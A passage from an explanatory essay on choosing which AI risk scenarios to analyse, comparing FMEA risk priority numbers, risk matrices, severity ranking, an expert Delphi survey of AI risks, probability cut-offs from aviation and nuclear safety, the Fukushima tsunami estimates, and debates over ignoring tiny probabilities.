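Suppose an AI developer ranked scenarios by risk priority number (RPN), which multiplies scores for severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection. In one scenario, a model helps someone cause mass deaths (severity 10), but such misuse is rare (2) and the developer's checks are good at catching it (2). In another, a model sometimes miscalculates customers' refunds, which is moderately serious, moderately common and moderately hard to notice (4 for each). The first scenario's RPN is 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 and the second's is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, so the developer would look at refunds first. But nobody can check the first scenario's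 occurrence score against experience, and if that score should have been 4, the scenario's RPN would be 80 and the order would reverse.

*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) explains that the arithmetic is also unsound. The scores are ordinal, so a severity of 4 is worse than a severity of 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, and multiplying the scores has no clear meaning. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur as an RPN, and some can arise from 24 different combinations of scores. The effect of a small change also varies. A severity of 3 with other scores of 8 and 8 gives 192, as does a severity of 8 with other scores of 3 and 8, but raising severity by one point adds 64 in the first case and 24 in the second.

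Shebl and colleagues also compared severity scores with incident reports. Two teams in an English hospital trust had scored possible failures in the use of two antibiotics, mostly between 5 and 7 for severity. Staff who reported similar incidents to the trust's database had recorded no harm or minor harm. The comparison covers only 13 matching incidents, and staff do not report every mistake. But the researchers suggest that people who imagine a failure in advance may assume its worst effects, and analysts of unprecedented AI scenarios always have to imagine failures in advance.

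In 2019 the American and German car industry associations, AIAG and VDA, replaced the RPN in a joint handbook. AIAG (2019) presented it as the first international guide to FMEA, and VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023) describes how separate American and German rating tables had confused suppliers. Gray (2019), in *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook*, a presentation for AIAG, gives a separate reason for abandoning the RPN: it weights all three factors equally and cannot distinguish between combinations with the same product.

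Barsalou gives an example of two failures that both score 120. The first could kill or seriously injure someone, but the checks for it are excellent (severity 10, occurrence 6, detection 2). The second would get past every check, but customers would hardly notice it (severity 2, occurrence 6, detection 10). The new method gives the first a High *action priority* and the second a Low one.

A team finds the action priority by looking up the severity, occurrence and detection scores in a table that gives most weight to severity and least to detection. For a High priority, the team must improve its controls or document why the existing ones are enough. For a Medium priority it should do one or the other, and for a Low priority it may choose to do nothing. The ratings show how urgent action is, not how large the risk is.

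Earlier practice already required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN (Quality Digest, 2020), so the change was less abrupt than it sounds. It may not affect the amount of work much either. Barsalou simulated 10,000 combinations of scores and found that acting on High and Medium priorities required about as many actions as acting on every RPN of 100 or more.

Even a severe failure, with a severity score of 7 or 8, gets a Low priority if its occurrence score is 1, however poor the checks are. A carmaker can support an occurrence score of 1 with years of records from similar parts. An AI team that gave the same score to an unprecedented scenario might only be recording that the scenario had not happened yet.

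### Risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with categories of severity along one side and likelihood along the other. Each cell is coloured by risk level, usually green for low, yellow for medium and red for high. Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend that AI companies use matrices to compare and prioritise risks. Matrices are quick to use, and people with different expertise can discuss a scenario by arguing about which cell it belongs in.

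The best-known critique is Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10 per cent. One reason is that very different risks can receive the same rating. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016) gives an example in which scenarios with the same score differ in risk by a factor of almost a thousand. Cox also showed that a matrix can give a smaller risk the higher rating, and that two users can give the same risk opposite ratings.

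A risk matrix can do worse than chance when severe events are rare and mild ones are common. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains Cox's example, in which severity and frequency are each rated low or high. A hazard that is low on both is a low risk, one that is high on both is a high risk, and any other is a medium risk. Suppose that both scales run from 0 to 1, that "high" begins at 0.5, and that every hazard's frequency equals 0.75 minus its severity.

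| Hazard | Severity | Frequency | Matrix rating | Severity × frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.40 | Low | 0.140 |
| C | 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |

Hazard B has more than twice the risk of the others but gets the lowest rating. The ratings are reversed along the whole line, because every hazard in the low cell has a product of at least 0.125 and no hazard in a medium cell exceeds that figure. When a low hazard is compared with a medium one, the matrix therefore ranks every such pair in the wrong order, whereas random guessing would get about half of them right.

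More severe AI failures are probably also less likely, because they usually require more things to go wrong. In the invented phishing example at the start, minor disruption was 19 times as likely as a grid failure. Someone with numerical estimates could measure the relationship between severity and likelihood and correct for it, but *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) points out that a matrix's categories are too coarse for this.

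Vatanpour and colleagues tested how much the problem matters in practice, using twelve infections that patients in Canada could catch from donated blood. Severity and frequency had a strong negative correlation of −0.81. Calculated risks within the low category varied by a factor of a thousand, but every infection in the medium category had a higher calculated risk than every infection in the low one. To reproduce Cox's error, the researchers had to add four artificial hazards that fitted the trend in the data. Worse-than-chance results are therefore possible with realistic data, but a negative correlation does not guarantee them. The researchers concluded that people should keep using matrices to inform decisions, but not to determine them.

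Careful colouring removes some of the errors, but a review in JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, found that most of the papers it examined had coloured their matrices inconsistently. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) sets out Cox's rules for colouring. Every risk in a red cell should be greater than every risk in a green one, a small change in a risk should not move it directly from green to red, and cells with equal risks should share a colour as far as possible. Only one three-colour scheme for a three-by-three matrix satisfies these rules. In that scheme, the top right cell is red, the left column and bottom row are green, and the other three cells are yellow.

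This result is a problem for anyone who studies unlikely catastrophes. The bottom row covers the least likely events, down to a probability of zero, so even its most severe cell includes scenarios with almost no risk. None of the cells in that row can be red, and the other rules make them all green. A consistent matrix therefore gives a very unlikely extinction scenario the same colour as a very unlikely billing error. A team could add rows to separate 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million, but it would then need the precise probability estimates it had hoped to avoid.

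Ratings also depend on how finely the analyst divides the scenarios. If an analyst splits a scenario with a 1 in 100 chance of happening into 100 equally likely variants, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance. All of them might move from yellow to green although the danger has not changed, and the analyst cannot add the green ratings together. The international standard on risk assessment techniques, which Vatanpour and colleagues quote, lists this as a limitation of matrices.

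### Ranking by severity alone

Aircraft engineers prioritise their work by the severity of possible failures. In a functional hazard assessment, they list what an aircraft must be able to do, such as slow down after landing, and ask what would happen if it couldn't. They begin early in the design, often before anyone has chosen the components, so they may have no failure rates to use. They classify each failure by the worst effect they consider credible, from no safety effect to catastrophic.

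Suppose an aircraft loses its ability to slow down and the crew have no warning. It could run off the end of the runway at high speed, which engineers would class as catastrophic. If the crew know about the failure in time, they can choose a longer runway and call out the fire service, so the failure belongs in a less severe class.

A failure's class determines how deeply the engineers analyse it. For a minor failure, they may only need to check that the design isolates it from more important systems. A catastrophic one usually requires a detailed analysis with fault trees, to show among other things that it meets a target of about one occurrence per billion flight hours. The engineers consider probability after they have decided what to study.

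Considering severity before likelihood makes sense for AI when estimates of likelihood are guesswork. If a team has the same vague idea of every scenario's probability, ranking scenarios by expected damage gives the same order as ranking them by severity, so the team can skip estimating likelihood. Starting with likelihood would also let a developer in a hurry dismiss almost any scenario by assigning it a low probability that nobody could check.

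The argument for ranking by severity fails if severity and probability are related. If each tenfold increase in deaths makes a scenario a hundred times less likely, expected damage falls tenfold at each step, and the ranking puts the scenarios in exactly the wrong order. A team that suspects such a relationship has some information about likelihood, even if it cannot give a figure for any one scenario.

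A more basic objection is that an analyst can turn almost any AI scenario into a catastrophe by adding steps. A mistranslated sentence is a nuisance, but it might be in a diplomatic message that arrives during a military crisis between two countries with nuclear weapons. Each added step is possible, and together they move the scenario from the bottom of the ranking to the top. If analysts can keep adding steps, every scenario ends up in the highest class and the team is no closer to choosing one.

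Aviation engineers avoid this partly because an aircraft has a limited set of functions, and losing some of them, such as the reading lights, clearly endangers no one. A general-purpose AI model has no fixed list of functions. Engineers also consider only credible effects, and decades of flying experience help them decide which effects are credible. That judgement includes a rough view of likelihood, so even this method does not rely on severity alone.

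An AI team could make the judgement more consistent by limiting how many further failures a scenario may assume. With a limit of one, the mistranslation would remain a nuisance, because a diplomat would probably query a strange message before anyone acted on it. But the team would also underrate real accidents that need several failures at once. A limit of two or three would reduce that risk but admit more far-fetched scenarios.

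### An expert ranking of 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked experts to judge severity and likelihood together. The study, by the research group MIT FutureTech, used the 24 categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository. Its 272 participants came from 37 countries and worked in universities, industry, government and civil society. To qualify, they needed at least two years in a relevant role or three substantial research contributions. Nearly four in five lived in Europe or North America.

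The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. Experts rated only risks within their expertise, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

MIT FutureTech asked experts how likely each level of harm was over the next five years, assuming that organisations and governments took no additional measures against AI risks. Each expert divided 100 points among five levels: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. For physical harm, "substantial" meant 1 to 99 casualties and "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths. Financial losses of more than $100 billion also counted as catastrophic, as did civilisation-scale harm to things such as democracy or privacy. The experts then repeated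 the exercise, assuming that organisations and governments made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

Five risks had the highest mean severity, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance of catastrophe, practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities of AI systems | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
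| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

The mean severities are almost identical, so the order within this group matters little. Competition ties for the highest mean severity but has a lower chance of catastrophe than three of the others, and practical measures reduce that chance by more than half. With those measures, environmental harm (12 per cent) and inequality and unemployment (11 per cent) also rank among the five risks most likely to be catastrophic.

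These results support the objection to ranking by severity alone, because a rule that selected every risk with a credible route to catastrophe would exclude none of the 24. The experts gave 18 of them at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe without new measures, and all 24 at least a 5 per cent chance even with practical measures.

Mean severity has the same weakness as other calculations with ordinal scores. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that it is the average of the levels from 1 to 5, weighted by their probabilities. A catastrophic outcome therefore counts only five times as much as a negligible one, although it could kill more than a million people. The group plots this average against the combined probability of substantial, severe and catastrophic harm, but both figures come from the same distribution, and different risks can share a point on the chart. Suppose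 one risk has a 75 per cent chance of negligible harm and a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe. Another has a 25 per cent chance of negligible harm, a 50 per cent chance of minor harm and a 25 per cent chance of substantial harm. Both have a mean of 2.0 and a 25 per cent chance of at least substantial harm. A team choosing what to analyse would do better to look at the full distributions, which the researchers also publish.

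The categories are also broad. Weapons and cyberattacks cover both a state's autonomous weapons programme and a lone criminal with an ordinary chatbot, and they overlap with the dangerous capabilities category. The result might persuade a team to study weapons, but it could not help them choose between those two scenarios.

Saeri and colleagues found that experts' average expectations clustered around substantial harm, but that experts disagreed sharply, and most of all, about the probability of catastrophe. They disagreed more about risks with no historical record, such as misaligned AI and the concentration of power, than about risks such as cybercrime, where past cases provide some guidance. When the researchers asked everyone to name the three risks that concerned them most, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 26.8 per cent of the lists. Overreliance on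 AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth on this measure but twentieth by severity.

The absolute figures are even less reliable than the ranking. The participants were specialists in AI risk, and people who volunteer for such surveys may be more worried than their colleagues. The researchers report that their results agree with forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, but they also cite forecasting tournaments that put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent. The difference is partly because one of those tournaments defined a catastrophe as 800 million deaths. It may also be because specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accuracy do.

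## Discarding scenarios below a probability cut-off

A ranking does not show a team where to stop. Engineers often use a cut-off, a probability or frequency below which they screen a scenario out or accept it as it is. They write these small figures as powers of ten, so 10⁻⁹ means one in a billion.

| Field | What the rule applies to | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | A failure condition that could destroy an aircraft | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour |
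| Nuclear power | An initiating event | 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year, or 10⁻⁶ if two sets of safety equipment would also have to fail |
| Nuclear power | An external hazard, such as a meteorite | 10⁻⁶ core-damage accidents a year, or 10⁻⁸ for some newer designs |
| Nuclear waste | A feature, event or process at the Yucca Mountain repository | 10⁻⁸ a year |

The units of a cut-off matter as much as its exponent. For an aircraft that flies 3,000 hours a year, the aviation limit is 3 × 10⁻⁶ a year, which is 300 times the repository figure. If people send an AI model a billion requests a day, a failure with a 10⁻⁹ chance per request happens about once a day.

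### One in a billion per flight hour

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) traces the aviation limit back to Concorde in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its advisory circular AC 25.1309-1B. In the 1960s British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that all catastrophic system failures together should occur less than once in 10 million hours. At first they set no figure for any single failure condition, but checking the total meant analysing every hazard, which proved onerous. They therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

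10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The limit depends on the assumption that an aircraft has 100 such conditions. If it had 1,000, each exactly at the limit, its systems alone would cause one severe accident per million hours, which was the rate from all causes combined when the regulators began.

The FAA describes a failure at this level as one that nobody expects to see on any aircraft of a given type during the lives of all those aircraft. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would log 90 million hours. A failure condition exactly at the limit would have about a 9 per cent chance of occurring in that time.

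The FAA requires more than a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is, and a low calculated probability is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. The FAA also thinks that nobody can yet usefully quantify flight crew errors. It exempts emergency evacuation equipment from the calculation because evacuations vary too much, and instead accepts particular design features or reliability demonstrations.

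Engineers mostly use the aviation limit to decide whether to accept a design, but the circular also has a rule for choosing what to analyse. Under that rule, they need not consider a single failure in combination with an operating or environmental condition rarer than about 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.

### Screening at nuclear plants

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and the American Nuclear Society (ANS) publish the US standard for PRA. It lets analysts drop an initiating event that occurs less than once in 10 million reactor-years. They can also drop one that occurs less than once in a million reactor-years if core damage would require at least two independent sets of safety equipment to fail as well. Finally, they can drop events that develop so slowly that staff would almost certainly notice and correct them before the plant had to shut down.

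The 10⁻⁷ rule does not apply to a rupture of the reactor vessel or to accidents that bypass the containment, the structure that holds in radioactive material. A leak of high-pressure coolant into weaker pipes outside the containment is one such bypass. These events defeat the defences that make other accidents survivable, so a low frequency alone does not justify excluding them. The NRC's model of a reference plant keeps vessel rupture and several of these leaks among its 36 initiating events, although the analysts removed leak paths that had a negligible effect on the results.

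External hazards have a separate limit. Analysts at older plants can drop a hazard that would cause core damage less than once in a million years, or 10⁻⁶ a year (Fiely, Gaussa and colleagues, 2026, *Screening of Other External Hazards*). That is 1 per cent of the 10⁻⁴ a year that the NRC treats as the upper limit for many decisions about a plant. Some newer reactors have an estimated core damage frequency of about 10⁻⁶ a year, so in *RG 1.200, Rev. 3*, its guide to acceptable PRAs, the NRC tells analysts to adjust the screening value for safer designs. For these reactors, 1 per cent of the total would be about 10⁻⁸ a year.

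Fiely and colleagues, who work for the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse, object that this creates work without making anyone safer. In a simplified calculation, they estimate the frequency of a damaging meteorite strike at about 6 × 10⁻⁸ a year. An old plant could ignore this hazard while a new plant next door could not, though both face the same meteorites. They also suggest excluding meteorites more than 1.5 kilometres wide from the analysis, because a strike by one would put a large fraction of humanity at risk and a damaged reactor would add little to the harm.

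The lower cut-off makes sense if the aim is an accurate total, since an omission of 6 × 10⁻⁸ is 6 per cent of a new plant's total and a negligible part of an old one's. Westinghouse's engineers have the better argument for a team choosing what to analyse, because the absolute size of a danger matters more to the public than its share of a small total.

Analysts use another cut-off within the calculation. Their software can generate enormous numbers of failure combinations, so they discard those below a chosen frequency. The NRC wants that value to be low enough that reducing it further would not materially change the results. Suppose the total is 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ a year with a cut-off of 10⁻⁹, 2.6 × 10⁻⁵ with 10⁻¹⁰, 2.70 × 10⁻⁵ with 10⁻¹¹ and 2.72 × 10⁻⁵ with 10⁻¹². The analysts can settle on 10⁻¹¹, because going ten times lower adds less than 1 per cent. This check takes little effort when a computer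 does the work, but an AI team that needed two weeks of specialists' time for each extra scenario would have to do the analysis that the cut-off was meant to avoid.

### Ten thousand years at Yucca Mountain

The US government planned to bury spent nuclear fuel under Yucca Mountain in Nevada until it stopped funding the project in 2010. The Department of Energy (DOE) had to show that the repository would remain safe for thousands of years. *Hazards and scenarios examined for the Yucca Mountain disposal system* (Rechard, Freeze and Perry, 2014) describes how the DOE's analysts chose what to model. They listed features such as fractures in the rock, events such as earthquakes and processes such as seeping water, then screened the list. For the 2008 licence application, they considered 374 items and excluded 222.

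Analysts could drop an item because a regulation excluded it, because it was too unlikely, or because it would not significantly change the results. To show that an item was too unlikely, they could argue that it was not credible at the site, as with a tsunami in the interior of a continent, or show that its frequency was below the cut-off. The federal rule, *Are there limits on what DOE must consider in the performance assessments?* (Electronic Code of Federal Regulations), forbids the Department of Energy to include anything with less than one chance in 100 million per year of occurring.

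The rule includes no explanation for the figure. One likely reason is that the government's 1985 standard for repositories allowed up to a 1 in 1,000 chance of a release ten times the basic limit over 10,000 years. An event ten times less likely than that could hardly affect whether a repository met the standard.

Before 2008, the cut-off was one chance in 10,000 over 10,000 years. This is the same as the new cut-off of 10⁻⁸ a year for an event that could happen at any time, but Rechard and colleagues point out that the two can differ for other events. For example, the old rule would exclude a 1 in 100,000 chance that a container is defective from the start. The new rule would not, because the whole chance falls in the first year, where it is a thousand times the cut-off. The new rule is more lenient over long periods, because an event with a 10⁻⁸ chance each year has about a 1 per cent chance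 of happening within a million years.

The cut-off also influenced what scientists researched. An early estimate put the chance of a new volcano disrupting the repository just above the cut-off, so the project had to keep the event in its analysis. Scientists spent years dating nearby volcanic cones, and in 1995 and 1996 ten experts weighed competing models of where and how often magma would rise. A slightly lower estimate might have ended the work, even though the evidence would have been just as uncertain.

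### Small risks add up

A thousand scenarios, each with a frequency of 10⁻⁷ a year, have a combined frequency of 10⁻⁴ a year. A nuclear analyst who discarded them one by one could overlook a risk as large as the limit for core damage. A cut-off is therefore safe only if someone has considered how many scenarios it will remove.

The British regulators' method deals with this by starting from the combined frequency, *T*, that a team will accept from everything it discards. If the team might discard *N* scenarios, the cut-off should be no higher than *T*/*N*. For example, an AI team that accepted a total of 10⁻⁴ a year and had the 7,440 scenarios left after the quick sort in the opening example would need a cut-off of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ a year. The team would first have to decide how finely to divide scenarios, because splitting one into enough variants can bring all of them below any cut-off.

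A cut-off based on probability alone also does not account for the size of the harm. Aviation rules allow less severe failures to happen more often, with limits of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour for major failures and 10⁻⁷ for hazardous ones. But their most severe class includes any failure that would kill two or more people, and even the largest aircraft carries only hundreds. The worst AI scenarios could kill far more. If 10⁻⁷ is the right cut-off for a scenario that would kill 1,000 people, the cut-off for one that would kill a billion would have to be 10⁻¹³ to keep the expected number of deaths the same.

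### When the estimate itself is wrong

Any very low figure depends on the argument that produced it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how much difference this makes. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. The expert's calculation gives the probability of X if A is true, but the decision depends on the probability of X overall:

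P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

Here ¬A means that the argument is flawed. Suppose a safety report calculates a probability of 10⁻⁹. Readers think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. Then:

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

That is a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake in the argument. A much lower calculated probability would barely change the estimate. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that a physicist spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a black-hole disaster. With the same doubts about the argument, the estimate would still be about one in a million.

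The total probability depends heavily on the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues admit is usually the hardest number to estimate. The total rises to 10⁻⁴ if that chance is 1 in 10, but is only 2 × 10⁻⁹ if it is one in a million.

There is better evidence about how often arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of biomedical retractions, which suggests that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Experts have also made serious errors when the stakes were high. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving lithium-7.

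A flaw in a risk analysis does not always mean that the danger was underestimated. One analysis of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an accelerator in New York State, put the risk of producing a form of matter that could destroy the Earth below 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each would make the chance of a flaw about 0.3 per cent. The accelerator had run for five years when two researchers noticed that such arguments relied on the Earth's survival. Anyone alive to study the question would observe that survival even if such disasters were common. After the researchers corrected for this, their upper limit was 10⁻¹² a year, lower than the earlier one.

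Ord and colleagues argue that when an estimated probability is already close to zero, almost any correction will raise it, though they accept that in general more uncertainty could just as well mean a lower probability. To reduce the uncertainty, they suggest finding a second argument that does not depend on the first. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. A study of the black-hole risk at the LHC used three arguments, each meant to hold if the previous ones failed.

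Under the formula, a single argument can justify discarding a scenario at a cut-off of 10⁻⁷ only if the product of P(¬A) and P(X | ¬A) is below 10⁻⁷. If each is 1 in 1,000, their product is 10⁻⁶, so the argument cannot justify discarding the scenario, however low a probability it gives.

### The tsunami estimates at Fukushima

A hazard can also be left out of an analysis before anyone compares its probability with a cut-off. In the 1960s, engineers designed the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height that waves from the 1960 Chile earthquake had reached at a nearby port. Reactors 1 to 4 stood about 10 metres above sea level. The owner, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), raised its estimate of the tsunami height to 5.7 metres in 2002, using a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, and to 6.1 metres in 2009.

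Also in 2002, a government earthquake research body warned that a major tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere along the trench off Japan's north-eastern coast, including off Fukushima, where there was no record of one. It put the chance over 30 years at about 20 per cent for the whole trench and 6 per cent for any particular stretch. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers used this forecast to calculate a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres at the plant. Managers did not think the forecast was well enough established to act on and asked the engineering society to study it. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami of about 14 to 15 metres flooded the plant's electrical equipment and most of its emergency generators, and three reactors melted down.

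A 6 per cent chance in 30 years is about 2 × 10⁻³ a year, or 20,000 times the nuclear cut-off of 10⁻⁷. Someone who gave the forecast only a 1 in 10 chance of being right should still have used at least 2 × 10⁻⁴. But TEPCO based its official estimates on earthquakes known from the historical record, so it gave a disputed possibility no weight until experts agreed on it.

The managers had some reason to doubt the forecast. A Tokyo court acquitted three former executives in 2019, partly because it did not consider the forecast reliable enough to oblige them to shut the plant down. But much less evidence is needed to justify analysing a hazard than closing a power station.

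### Whether it is rational to ignore tiny probabilities

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone should treat a small probability as zero. Much of the debate concerns a puzzle called Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to repay you with magic. You don't believe him, but if you always choose the option with the highest expected value, he can get you to hand over the wallet by promising a large enough reward.

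Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) that people who maximise expected utility will needlessly end up poor. He would treat very small probabilities as zero, however much is at stake. Nicholas Smith argues in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014) that decisions need only limited precision. Just as a carpenter does not measure a shelf to the nearest atom, a decision-maker may ignore outcomes below some probability, which can differ from one decision to the next.

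Neither argument establishes a cut-off that everyone should use. In the eighteenth century, the naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, which was roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, because healthy men of that age did not worry about that risk. An aviation regulator would consider this cut-off far too high.

Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson raise a dilemma in *Against the De Minimis Principle* (2020). Suppose someone is certain to die, but in one of 100 million equally likely ways. If a cut-off of 10⁻⁷ applies to each way separately, the rule ignores every one of them, even though death is certain. If it applies to the overall chance of death, using it requires estimating the probability of every way of dying, which people with limited time and information cannot do. Engineers face both problems, and the British regulators' assumption of 100 failure conditions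 was a practical compromise between the two ways of applying a cut-off.

Petra Kosonen argues in *Probability Discounting and Money Pumps* that people who ignore small probabilities can make a series of choices that is certain to leave them worse off. For example, suppose a developer ignores any chance below one in a million. It has arranged a $1,000 safeguard in case a certain customer signs up, which has a 1 in 100 chance. If the customer signs up, the safeguard would prevent a disaster that otherwise has a 1 in 100,000 chance.

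Before the customer signs up, the overall chance of disaster without the safeguard is 1 in 10 million, so the developer ignores it and pays a $1 fee to cancel the safeguard, which saves an expected $10. If the customer then signs up, the chance of disaster rises to 1 in 100,000, which the developer can no longer ignore, so it pays another $1 to restore the safeguard. It has lost money whatever happens and has no more protection than at the start.

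Defenders of cut-offs can reply that the developer should plan both decisions together and keep to the plan. Kosonen considers ways of avoiding the loss but still thinks the argument counts against ignoring small probabilities. Defenders can also say that without any cut-off, the mugger's argument works again. Ord and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that opposing possibilities cancel out when neither has a plausible mechanism. For example, dropping a pencil might conceivably destroy the world, but so might holding on to it.

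The dispute matters less for choosing analyses than for choosing actions. A team can set a scenario aside because studying it would take more work than the answer is worth, without claiming that its probability is zero. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which discusses how society should assess risks with extreme consequences, also denies that Pascal's mugging is relevant to AI. It notes that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are very far from tiny.

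### Using cut-offs when AI frequencies are unknown

OpenAI and Anthropic give no numerical cut-off in their published criteria for choosing risks. They would have trouble applying one, because nobody knows the frequency of a catastrophic AI scenario to within a factor of ten.

Uncertainty on that scale tends to keep scenarios in. Suppose a team's middle estimate for a scenario is 10⁻⁸ a year, a tenth of a 10⁻⁷ cut-off, but it sees a 5 per cent chance that the true figure is at least 100 times higher. If the uncertainty follows a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a scale of powers of ten, then:

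mean = median × e^(σ²/2), where σ = ln(100) ÷ 1.645 ≈ 2.8

The mean is about 50 times the middle estimate, or 5 × 10⁻⁷, so the team keeps the scenario. If the team had the same middle estimate but were confident in it to within a factor of ten, the mean would be 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ and the team would discard the scenario. A team that screens by its middle estimate alone will therefore discard too many scenarios.

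Operating experience cannot narrow the range of probability estimates enough to justify a cut-off of 10⁻⁷ a year. If *n* years pass without an event, the upper limit on its annual probability is about 3/*n*, so a team would need 30 million years of safe operation to support a limit that low.

A cut-off this low would remove almost no whole categories of scenario. The lowest tournament forecast that Saeri and colleagues cite is a 0.01 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030. Spread over five years, that is about 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year, or 200 times the cut-off. A scenario would usually have to be much narrower than a whole category to fall below the cut-off.

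A cut-off can still remove a scenario if one of its steps is rare for reasons unrelated to AI. A chain of events cannot be more likely than its least likely step. If a scenario requires a meteorite to hit a particular data centre, the team can discard it without estimating anything about the AI system. This works only if the step's frequency is well established and no attacker or AI system could make the step more likely, so this method will not remove many of the scenarios that worry people.

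Aviation's ban on catastrophic single failures is more useful here, because engineers can apply it without knowing how often a failure occurs. Touzet and colleagues compared five industries, including aviation and nuclear power, and found that all five combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. They warn that such guarantees are hard to give for current AI models, whose inner workings developers do not fully understand. But a team that cannot guarantee that a safeguard will hold can still ask whether the safeguard's failure alone would be enough to cause a catastrophe and, if so, analyse that scenario however unlikely it seems.

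## Choosing scenarios when no probability can be given

Sometimes a team cannot even guess a scenario's probability because nobody has thought of the scenario yet. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) say the central limitation of current AI risk analysis is that analysts cannot complete the list of large-scale harms to which they would assign probabilities. They also describe the "Lucretius problem", the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. The engineers who designed the Fukushima plant to withstand a tsunami as high as the 1960 one made this mistake. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that analysts systematically generate and refine catastrophic scenarios, and combine this with quantitative work.

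Engineers often choose what to analyse without using probabilities. They may pick one severe accident that a design must survive, specify an attacker, work backwards from a disaster, or study how people and machines keep a system under control. These methods still depend on judgement, but mostly about things other than likelihood.

### The maximum credible accident

In the 1950s and 1960s the US Atomic Energy Commission had to license reactors with almost no record of accidents. Its staff chose a "maximum credible accident", the worst one they thought could realistically happen, and asked the owner to show that the plant could survive it without harming the public. Engineers later called this a design basis accident.

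The regulators used physics to choose the scenario for a water-cooled reactor. Shutting a reactor down stops the chain reaction, but the radioactive material in the fuel still gives off enough heat to melt the fuel unless water covers the core. The worst accident therefore seemed to be the one that removed the water fastest, so the regulators imagined the largest coolant pipe suddenly breaking in two. They expected a plant that could cope with this to cope with smaller leaks too.

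This approach needs only one main analysis and no failure rates. But, as in aviation, calling a scenario "credible" involves a rough judgement about its likelihood. The regulators did not ask owners to show that a plant could survive a burst reactor vessel, which would have been worse than a broken pipe, because they did not think the vessel would burst.

Some engineers wanted to use probabilities instead. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, nuclear engineers were already using fault trees in the 1960s, but they had so little data that they used the results only to compare designs. In 1967 the British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer objected that design basis accidents were arbitrary. According to the same source, he proposed analysing a spectrum of accidents and limiting the probability of each according to how much radioactive iodine it would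 release.

Studying the large pipe break took up much of the available research effort. In 1963 engineers conceived a test programme in Idaho to study the rupture of a main coolant pipe, and the programme became the focus of US reactor safety research after public hearings on emergency cooling in the early 1970s.

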